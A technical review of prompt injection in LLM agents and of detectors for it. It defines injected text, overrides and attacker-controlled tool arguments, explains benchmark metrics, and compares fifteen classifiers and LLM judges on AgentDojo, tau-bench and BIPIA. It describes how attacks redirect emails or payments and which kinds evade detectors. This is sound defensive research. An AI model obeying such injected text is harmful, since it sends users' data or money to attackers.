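# Detecting Prompt Injection and Attacker-Controlled Tool Arguments in LLM Applications

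## Injected text, overridden instructions and attacker-chosen arguments

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker puts instructions the user never gave into text that the model will read. Email assistants are an obvious target because they read messages from strangers and can usually send their own. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has ranked prompt injection as the top risk for LLM applications three years in a row, according to *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026). The paper also cites a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract sensitive data by email without the victim clicking on anything.

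Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, would obey a command inside the text instead. Those first cases were direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the text where the model is likely to retrieve it, such as a web page or an email. The victim is another person, whose request leads the model to retrieve the text.

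Models still follow such text some of the time, so operators add detectors, which examine the incoming text, the model's internal activity or the action the model proposes, and raise an alarm. Whether a detector works depends on which of at least four things it is meant to detect.

### How outside text reaches the model

An agent is an LLM connected to tools, which are functions that fetch a page, search a mailbox or send a message. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives instructions from the developer and a request from the user, may look up documents and reason about a plan, and then writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, and the loop repeats.

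In the notation of He and colleagues, slightly simplified, the context at step t is

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁),

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's earlier actions and the O's are the observations that its tools have returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution conditioned on all of Hₜ. So an attacker who can write into a single observation can affect every action after it.

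*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that shows most of the difficulties. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague. The agent needs one tool to fetch the page and another, send_email(recipient, body), to send the message. The task requires text from the page to be used in the body, but that text must not set the recipient. The user has named the colleague, so the address should come from the user or the user's own contacts.

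By the time the agent writes the email, the model's input contains, in roughly this order, the developer's system instructions and the tool descriptions, the user's request, the model's own call to fetch the page, and the text of the page. Markers show where each part begins and which role it has (system, user, assistant or tool). By convention, the model should treat a tool result as information and never as instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens, the small units of text that a model reads, in the same sequence as everything else. As Gupta and Tembey point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted tokens, and no hard boundary in the architecture separates them.

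Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a form field and a program pastes it directly into a query. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the code and the values to the database separately. Willison at first hoped for a similar LLM interface, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current LLM architecture.

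A model can't ignore all text that follows a tool marker, because it needs a page's text to summarize the page. It has to use the text as information without obeying instructions in it, and training teaches this imperfectly. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell which marker surrounded a passage. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and marker disagreed. The classifiers' output mostly matched the style, so text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even when its marker labelled it as a tool result.

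The position of text in a prompt doesn't reliably identify its source either. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) describe the prompt as the output of a template that combines outside content with the user's instruction, and templates differ in which comes last. On the models of that time, injected text succeeded more often at the end of the outside content than at the beginning or in the middle. They suggest that models had learned to expect an instruction at the end because most training examples put it there.

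### Four events

If someone has added a sentence to the web page asking any AI that reads it to do something else, the page contains injected text, whether or not a model ever reads it.

The model may then register the text internally, meaning that its activations (the numbers it computes while reading) differ from those for a clean page in a way that marks the sentence as an instruction or an attack. If the model acts on the sentence instead of the user's request, that is an override. If a value from the page ends up in an argument that the page had no authority to set, such as the recipient, that argument is attacker-controlled.

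It is tempting to treat these as four stages of one process, but each can occur without the next. The injected sentence might sit in the page's footer in the same tone as the copyright notice, and the model's activations might look as they would for any footer. Text is present and nothing registers. Or the activations carry a clear trace of the sentence, and the agent sends the colleague an accurate summary anyway. (Recognition doesn't guarantee resistance either: in figures from Dong and colleagues that Gupta and Tembey cite, a small model named the risk in 47% of the injected turns that a probe had flagged, and still took no defensive action.)

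An injected instruction can override the user's without changing a tool argument. For example, the agent might drop the email and follow an instruction in the page to show the user an advertisement. He and colleagues exclude such text-only attacks from the scope of their defence, which examines tool calls. A monitor of this kind has nothing to examine when the agent makes no call.

In the last case, the page contains no instruction, only the colleague's name beside an email address that belongs to the attacker. The agent copies the address into the recipient field. It has fetched the page, summarised it and sent one email, as the user intended, but the summary has gone to the attacker. A classifier that searches the page for commands would correctly find none. Girrens and Wang (2026) make the same point in *SPA* with an invoice that lists the attacker's bank account. The sequence of actions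 is correct and no malicious instruction is needed, but the money goes to the wrong place. So the fourth event can occur without the third and, on a strict definition of injected text, even without the first.

In LLMail-Inject, a public challenge, participants tried to hijack an email assistant. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) sorts about 461,600 submissions by how far each one got. The challenge's defences caught 49.66% of them after the assistant had retrieved the message. Another 46.80% passed the defences but led to no tool call. In 0.72%, the attacker got the intended tool call with the right destination and content. Attempted attacks therefore outnumber fully successful ones by more than a hundred to one in this collection, so detecting an attack's presence is a very different task from detecting its success.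 Contest entries are a poor guide to the proportions among real attacks.

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides inputs into clean ones, injected ones that the model resists and injected ones that breach it. Most detectors refuse both kinds of injected input, so the user can lose a summary that the agent would have written correctly. *BASIS* therefore proposes a separate measure, the share of resisted injections that a defence rejects. If a model resists 50 injected pages and the defence blocks 40 of them, the figure is 80%, even if the defence has never blocked a clean page. An operator who wants tasks finished will count those 40 as errors, while one who wants to know that an attack is under way will count them as successes.

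### Extra calls and wrong values

Attacks that work through tools come in two forms. In a control-flow attack, the agent calls a tool that the task did not need. For example, an agent asked to summarise a page also transfers money. In a data-flow attack, the agent calls a tool that the task did need, but with a wrong value in an argument, such as a stranger's address in send_email. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It compares hijacking the control flow to running arbitrary code on a machine, and manipulating the outcome of an unchanged task to altering one parameter of a program that otherwise runs as written.

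He and colleagues consider data-flow attacks generally harder to defend against, because restricting the agent to the tools its task requires doesn't stop an attack that uses only those tools. Fixing the plan in advance fails for the same reason. If the agent commits to "fetch, summarise, send" before it reads the page, the page can no longer add a bank transfer, but it may still supply the address the summary is sent to.

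The boundary between control-flow and data-flow attacks is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose the agent emails the summary to the colleague and then sends a second copy to the attacker. He et al. classify attacks by the tools they need. This one needs only send_email, which the task already uses, so under their definition it is a data-flow attack. Girrens and Wang define control flow by which tools run and in what order, so under theirs the second email changes the control flow. Girrens and Wang's definition seems more useful for detection, since anyone comparing the agent's actions with the expected steps would notice an extra message.

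There are also cases in which injected text reaches a tool call and does little harm. The summary might quote the injected sentence, so that it lands in the body of the colleague's email. *CounterSteer* (2026) has a category for this, contamination, which covers injected text that leaks into a legitimate call the attacker did not target. The paper reports contamination but never counts it as compromise. In the email example that seems right, because the body is where text from the page belongs. For the same reason, a check on the recipient offers no protection against a page full of lies that the agent summarises faithfully. (Where a user has told the agent to do as a document says, researchers disagree about which outside instructions are legitimate at all.)

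A log of tool calls alone isn't enough to answer these questions, because a file update that the user requested and one that the attacker wanted may go through the same tool. *DefenseComposer* (2026) therefore separately records whether the attacker achieved their exact goal, whether the user's task was completed, and which calls changed something outside the model. The third record also captures attacks that partly succeeded.

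### The measurements

Most published results use some of the following six numbers. The first three examples in the table assume a test set of 1,000 harmless pages and 100 pages with injected text.

| Metric | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the detector flags | It flags 30 of 1,000 harmless pages: 3% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | Share of attacks that the detector flags | It flags 90 of 100 attacks: 90% |
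| TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at the threshold where the detector flags 1% of harmless items | A stricter threshold flags 10 harmless pages and 70 attacks: 70% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless item (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Attacks score 0.9 and 0.4, harmless pages 0.6 and 0.1. The attack scores higher in 3 of 4 pairs: 0.75 |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal | 12 of 200 attempts succeed: 6% |
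| Benign utility | Share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking | It completes 70 of 100 tasks: 70% |

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. If a detector scores 20 of 1,000 harmless pages above every attack and the other 980 below every attack, its AUROC is 0.98. But any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless pages is above every attack's score, so the TPR at 1% FPR is zero, and an operator who can't tolerate more false alarms would catch no attacks.

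AUROC also depends on which of the four events defines an attack. Gupta and Tembey scored five methods that read a model's internal state, once on successful attacks and once on failed ones, with the same 1,000 harmless inputs for comparison. On both models they tested, some methods did better on the successful attacks and the others did better on the failed ones.

Attack success rate (ASR) needs the most care because it depends on the agent's ability as well as the defence. An agent too weak to carry out the attacker's task will have a low ASR without being safe. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the more capable models of the time were often easier to attack, and gave weaker models' inability to carry out the attacker's task as a likely reason. A low ASR therefore means little without the benign utility. The paper also reports utility under attack, the share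 of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.

Benchmarks define success differently, and four come up very often. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each of which pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment to check whether, for example, the money was transferred or the email was sent.

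*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker instructions to give 1,054 test cases. An attack succeeds if the agent runs the tool the attacker named and, when the aim is data theft, also sends the data out. The benchmark therefore tests control-flow attacks and is of little use for studying wrong values in expected calls.

Yi and colleagues' BIPIA benchmark covers 250 attacker goals and five applications: summarisation and answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code. It examines what the model writes and involves no tool calls.

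τ-bench has no attacker at all. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set an agent to work in simulated customer-service conversations, with tools and a company policy to follow, and compare the final state of the database with the correct one. It contains 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), and is useful for finding out what a defence costs when nothing is wrong.

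Two attack success rates (ASRs) on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) used an LLM judge in its BIPIA experiments that counted an attack as successful if the response showed any influence from the injected text, and leaned towards yes when uncertain. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the model did the user's task and only mentioned the injected request in passing. AgentDojo would normally count the same attack as failed, because the model's behaviour would leave the environment unchanged.

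### What "reliable" could mean

A reliable detector can mean one that misses few attacks or one that raises few false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. A detector can also look good on false alarms only because the harmless test items were easy. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier on two collections of attacks, then ran it on NotInject, a set of harmless texts that contain words typical of attacks. It flagged 65.2% of them. When they added similar harmless texts to the training data, without changing the task, the figure fell to 0.6%.

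Reliability could also mean performing well on unfamiliar data. Researchers commonly split a dataset at random, which leaves near-copies of the test attacks in the training set. LLMail-Inject ran in two phases, so Hashmi and colleagues could train on the first and test on the second, which is closer to what an operator faces. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. For predicting whether a message would trigger a tool call, F1 was 0.527 on a random split and 0.077 across phases.

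A realistic attacker, as He and colleagues define it, knows neither the defence nor the user's task and has to write text that works in general, while an adaptive attacker knows both, watches how the system responds and keeps revising. They think an attacker with full knowledge is unlikely in practice and use the adaptive attacker as a stress test. Partial knowledge is easier to get, since many detectors are public and anyone can run them. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is not robust, so they designed AgentDojo to accept new attacks. They sometimes run several attacks on each case and count the defence as having failed if any one of them works. This approximates an attacker who picks the best existing method each time, but not one who writes a new method to evade the detector.

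## Classifiers and language-model judges that read untrusted text

A text detector reads a tool's output before the agent does and estimates whether someone has planted instructions in it. It looks for only the first of the four events. It can't determine whether the agent would have obeyed the text, and it doesn't examine the tool call that follows. Operators still use these detectors because adding one requires no change to the agent or its model.

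### From tool output to decision

Suppose the agent from the earlier example fetches a web page of 1,500 tokens. Many classifiers can't process that much at once, and software that cuts off the input at the limit leaves the rest of the page unscanned. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* takes 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises users to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. Sheltron AI's *Sheltron Prompt Guard 68M* takes 1,024 tokens and starts a new window every 768, so neighbouring windows share 256. On this page, the first window would cover tokens 1 to 1,024 and the second tokens 769 to 1,500, so any injected passage of up to 256 tokens would fall entirely within at least one window.

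Each window then goes through an encoder, a kind of language model that reads text without writing any. Its last layer outputs a raw score z, which the software converts into a probability of attack. For Sheltron the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

where T is a constant that the developers fitted on validation data. The models are small and fast. According to Meta, Prompt Guard 2 needs about 92 milliseconds for 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics chip, and a smaller version with 22 million parameters needs 19.

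Sheltron AI recommends taking the highest probability over all the windows. If the two windows score 0.03 and 0.91, the page scores 0.91. That is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the software flags the page. (An average would be 0.47, and the page would pass.) The drawback of taking the maximum is that every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless pieces of text, and its errors on different pieces are independent, it will wrongly flag a page of n harmless pieces with probability

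1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, calculated how often a combination of five detectors would flag harmless pages. The combination raised an alarm if any one detector did, and it flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. With an average of 6.7 such pieces per page, it would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

The operator decides what happens to a flagged output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a deployment that either drops the output or stops the task and asks a human. In both cases, the user loses the task if the alarm was false. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) mentions the option of letting the classifier handle clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a more expensive model or a human reviewer.

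### How training data sets the boundary

A classifier learns to detect attacks from labelled texts, not from a written definition. Its developers adjust its weights until the attacks score high and the harmless texts score low. The features it uses to separate those examples sometimes have little to do with whether a text is an attack.

For Prompt Guard, Meta counts a prompt as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The first version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it because the category was too broad to be useful. Under the newer definition, a page that only lists the attacker's email address beside the colleague's name is not malicious.

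The training objective matters too. Meta compared the two versions on a private set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, but TPR at 1% FPR, where an operator would set the threshold, rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in the objective that discourages the model from overfitting to its harmless examples.

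Classifiers commonly fail by learning to recognize words instead of intentions. "Ignore" is more common in recorded attacks than in ordinary requests, so a model can do well in training by reacting to the word alone. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports that a widely used classifier from the security company ProtectAI misclassified a programmer's harmless question about a compiler-style warning as an attack, with its attention concentrated on the word "ignore".

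To measure the problem, they built the NotInject test set. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. An LLM and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. The second version of ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 43% of the sentences, and the first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99%.

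Li and Liu then trained their own classifier, PIGuard (first released as InjecGuard). They began with 20 public datasets and added injections in formats that those datasets underrepresented, such as CSV files. The additions raised the share of attacks it caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but they made the trigger-word problem worse. The share of NotInject sentences it correctly passed fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

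To fix this, Li and Liu fed the trained model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged revealed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of the flagged tokens, added the sentences to the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model improved on both measures, correctly passing 87.3% of NotInject and catching 77.4% of attacks. When they instead continued training the existing model on the new data, it passed only 68.1% of NotInject.

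Li and Liu emphasise that they never trained on NotInject, but the same LLM wrote both the test sentences and the extra training sentences, using the same prompt and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words. The result shows that the method removes false alarms on sentences of that kind, but not how PIGuard treats a bank record or a calendar entry.

### Judges that also see the user's request

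A language-model judge is a general-purpose LLM that the operator prompts to look for injections. It needs no training on labelled attacks, and it can take the user's request into account. An instruction to make a bank transfer is suspicious on a page the user wants summarised, but normal in a bill the user wants paid. A classifier that reads only the instruction has to give it the same score in both cases.

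*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts such a judge in front of an agent. The judge decides whether a tool result contains an injected instruction, and can compare the text with the user's task to spot a mismatch. If it finds an injection, it copies out the injected passage. LLMs often get spaces and punctuation slightly wrong when copying, so the software searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing anything in between, and deletes the match. The agent then continues with the cleaned text. In the running example, the user would still get a summary of the page, whereas a detector that drops flagged outputs would leave the agent with nothing to summarise.

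PromptArmor reports results on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent and four types of attack, counting an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four succeeded. The attack success rate was 54.5% with no defence and zero with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The judge missed 0.13% of the contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. Utility under attack rose from 64.3% to 72.0% because the agent could finish tasks that the injections would otherwise have disrupted.

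Attackers could hijack the model more than half the time, but as a detector it judged the same attacks almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can recognise an injection it would have followed. An agent's vulnerability to injection is therefore a poor predictor of how well its model would work as a detector.

The judge model has to be capable enough, though. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of contaminated results with the standard prompt, apparently because the prompt didn't define "prompt injection". Adding a definition cut the misses to 15.7% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.2%. The smallest open Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.6% of clean results. When allowed to reason first, it missed 75.7% of contaminated ones instead. The 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.6% without reasoning and 15.8% with it, and the 32-billion-parameter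 model came close to zero on both kinds of error.

Memorisation of AgentDojo during training is unlikely to explain the judges' results. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginnings of the benchmark's texts, its completions came close to the originals for only 3.5% of them. The more serious limitation is that all four attack types in the main comparison are fixed templates from a single benchmark and address the model with explicit instructions.

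GPT-4o was also much slower than PIGuard in Li and Liu's comparison, taking nearly 8 seconds per input versus about 15 milliseconds. The delay would add up for an agent that reads dozens of tool results per task.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Operators choosing a detector usually have to rely on published benchmark scores. In November 2025, for example, Mozilla.ai compared open-source detectors in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and concluded that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. PIGuard had detected 96% of the attacks in BIPIA's emails and 94% of those in its tables. But the harmless examples were prompts from a different dataset, WildGuardMix, so a detector could score well partly by telling emails and tables from prompts. Even so, the published precision figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

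Liu asked whether such scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. The study covers fifteen detectors, most of them encoders with 68 million to 600 million parameters, and two LLM judges that see the user's request (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

Liu first needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. For each user task, AgentDojo includes the sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran those calls in the unmodified environment, without an LLM, and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. To get injected outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's own attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again and compared each output with the one from the clean run. Liu counted an output as injected if it had changed and as harmless otherwise.

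Liu first tried a simpler method, searching the outputs for the attack text. But AgentDojo reformats long passages when it prints them, so the search missed every instance of one attack type and labelled the outputs containing it as harmless. A study using those labels would have counted correct detections as false alarms.

Liu used the same replay method on τ-bench, which supplied 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacker, so Liu added InjecAgent's attack instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and obtained 584 injected outputs. The third test set came from BIPIA and used clean emails, tables and code answers as the harmless examples.

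The table gives results in per cent, ordered by detection rate on AgentDojo. False-positive rates are for clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates are at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | TPR, AgentDojo | TPR, τ-bench | TPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
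| Prismor | 6.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 0.0 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.1 | 21.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 31.7 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | 4.4 | 57.4 | 54.3 | 14.9 |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 5.4 | 55.3 | 78.3 | 8.3 |
| TestSavant | 3.2 | 1.8 | 27.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| JasperLS | 78.5 | 93.1 | 23.4 | 18.7 | 4.9 |
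| Sentinel v2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 20.2 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 4.4 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 36.0 |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1 | 1.4 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 1.4 |
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 23.3 | 0.4 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA by a wide margin but close to the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. When the threshold is raised so that it flags only 1% of harmless outputs, it catches almost no attacks. It flags AgentDojo's harmless confirmation that a password has changed with a score of 1.00. The retraining on trigger words evidently didn't prepare it for short machine-written messages.

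A classifier's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose doesn't predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs, which would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues had measured 28.4% for a ProtectAI classifier on the same benchmark, so Liu's set-up is unlikely to explain the high rate.

To compare whole rankings, Liu used Kendall's τ, a statistic unrelated to τ-bench. Ignoring ties, it is

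τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of detectors that two benchmarks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs.

For detection at 1% FPR, the rank correlation τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With so few detectors, none of these differs significantly from zero. At 0.01, knowing which of two detectors did better on BIPIA is almost no help in guessing which does better on AgentDojo. At 0.28, the guess would be right about 64% of the time. For false-positive rates on the two agent benchmarks, τ was 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. An operator can therefore use one agent benchmark to learn something about a detector's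 false alarms elsewhere, but much less about the attacks it will catch.

The judges performed fairly well, and the Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo because its training data ends six months before the benchmark appeared. Both judges scored well below Horizon-Labs on the two agent benchmarks, which seems to conflict with PromptArmor's near-perfect results. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Liu's judges have 7 and 8 billion parameters, and in Shi and colleagues' tests a model of that size also missed a substantial share of attacks. Liu's finding that specialised classifiers beat judges applies to small judges.

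The user's request helped less when Liu gave it to Sheltron, a small classifier. Sheltron can accept the request as a trusted segment, although its developers don't document that use. With the request included, Sheltron's AUROC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, and the share of τ-bench's clean outputs that it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron was probably never trained on such input.

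### What the training data explains

PIGuard's training data is public, so Liu could search it for benchmark text. The data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs (whole emails, tables and code answers, with and without attacks). It reproduces word for word 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half and 31% of the clean emails.

PIGuard was trained on one half of the BIPIA dataset, and Liu's main results use only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in PIGuard's training data. This split is standard practice, but both halves come from the same source and place attacks in the same kinds of documents. PIGuard's detection rate was 95.1% on the test half alone and 97.9% when Liu included the training half as well. The difference is small, so PIGuard had evidently learned the general look of a BIPIA input.

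A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard detect it in a different kind of text. PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only in short prompts. In τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Training on the exact wording did not improve detection in the tool outputs. The comparison is clean because every τ-bench injection has the same form, but it includes only nine unseen attacks.

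Horizon-Labs, by contrast, came first on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks in the five of its training sources that have injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form. Some developers warn users about this limitation. The documentation of *prompt guard oss small*, another small classifier, says it wasn't designed to detect malicious instructions in documents, web pages, emails and tool output.

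The explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but they are the only two detectors whose data Liu could audit, and the search finds only exact copies. It fits other detectors in the table less well. Prompt Guard 2's developers don't mention training it on agent inputs, yet it kept false alarms near zero on both agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the attacks. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. The form of the training data clearly matters, but the training objective and the choice of labels probably do too.

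### Missed attacks and the effect of format

BIPIA sorts its attacks by goal, so Liu could see which kinds each detector misses. Task-irrelevant injections, which ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task, were the hardest to detect. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 93% of them. The first Prompt Guard was next with 39%, and no other detector that Liu broke down by attack goal exceeded 20%.

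The detectors miss different kinds of attacks in the other groups. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that alter how the model answers the user's own question, but only 16% of "active" code attacks. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the active code attacks and 1% of the injections that alter the answer. Liu had asked the judge whether the text tried to get the assistant to perform actions or tasks that the user hadn't requested, and told it to let ordinary requests between people pass. An attack that only changes the style of an answer may not count as an action or a task. A different question might therefore have produced a different pattern, but Liu tried only one.

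How much the misses matter depends on whether the operator mainly wants to prevent harmful actions or to detect every attempt. An injection that makes an assistant recite something irrelevant is a nuisance. AgentDojo's attacks all try to make the agent take an action, such as transferring money, and Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender each caught more than 70% of them. But an operator who wants to know about every attempt, including an attacker's tests before a more harmful attack, would not learn about most task-irrelevant injections.

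The format in which a detector receives a tool output also affects its results. README files (the introductory pages of software projects) are full of HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed this markup, PIGuard's FPR on these files fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records, so that PIGuard received only the values, lowered its FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% and left its TPR almost unchanged. Sheltron accepts a marker that identifies the source of a text. It flagged 85.6% of τ-bench's clean outputs with the generic marker and 4.4% with the marker for tool results.

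These improvements are easy to make, and an operator should probably make them, but they help little at strict thresholds. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at 1% FPR, and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%. The more specific marker lowered Sheltron's detection on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%.

This sensitivity to format is also a reason to treat Liu's own figures with caution. Both agent benchmarks are simulations that return tidy synthetic records, and real web pages and API responses are messier. Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench, and another location, such as product reviews, might have favoured other detectors. All the attacks are fixed texts from public benchmarks, so the reported detection rates are upper limits on how often the detectors would catch attacks designed to evade them.

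Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used for the evaluation. This overstates every detector's performance, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance. With 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo test, five or six of them determine where the threshold falls. The Llama judge gave a few harmless outputs high scores, which makes its 55.3% result unstable, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. The study also includes no closed commercial detectors, such as Lakera Guard. In Li and Liu's tests, Lakera Guard correctly passed 87.6% of NotInject and caught 53.2% of attacks, but those results don't establish how well it performs on tool outputs.

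### Performance in other settings

Akinrele and Gowda reached a similar conclusion with prompts instead of tool outputs. They trained detectors ranging from simple word-count models to fine-tuned encoders on one pool of data, then tested them on that pool and on three collections not used in training. They scored the detectors with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts.

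Encoders performed best on familiar data and on a broad collection of harmful requests. When the harmless examples came from NotInject, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs performed best, with a macro-F1 of 0.81. On a large standard injection benchmark, the best detector combined a classifier based on the meaning of the text with hand-written rules about suspicious structure. Comparing detectors at a low false-positive rate instead often changed the ranking again.

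The training set had only 694 prompts, many of them harmful requests with no injection, so the study is weak evidence about which kind of model is best. Its most useful result concerns ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda tested without retraining. On the standard benchmark, it had the highest TPR at 1% FPR of the models they compared it with. With NotInject as the harmless examples, its TPR was zero at 1% FPR and 0.3% at 5% FPR. The attacks also differed between the two tests, but this failure is what one would expect from a detector that reacts to trigger words.

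Liu and colleagues built WAInjectBench around agents that browse the web. It contains 991 malicious texts from published attacks and 2,707 harmless ones of the same types, such as comments, emails, image captions and text from page interfaces. Two people checked each malicious text for explicit instructions and found them in 601. The other 390 are meant to influence the agent without explicitly instructing it.

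Each of the five text detectors tested caught at most 8.3% of the image captions that had no explicit instructions. The detectors were also tested on interface texts from an attack that tries to get the agent to enter the user's personal information in a field the attacker controls, and they caught none of those that had no explicit instructions. When such interface texts did contain explicit instructions, PromptArmor, with GPT-4o as the judge, caught 91.9% of them and Prompt Guard 2 caught all.

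Explicit instructions didn't guarantee detection either. PromptArmor caught 60.7% of the malicious comments and issue reports, and Prompt Guard 2 caught none. PromptArmor caught only 0.9% of one group of 216 malicious pop-ups, all of which contained explicit instructions. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the pages with the pop-ups when it was given screenshots. PromptArmor's TPR over all 991 pieces was 27.7%, whereas with the same model as judge it had missed only 0.23% of the contaminated tool results in AgentDojo.

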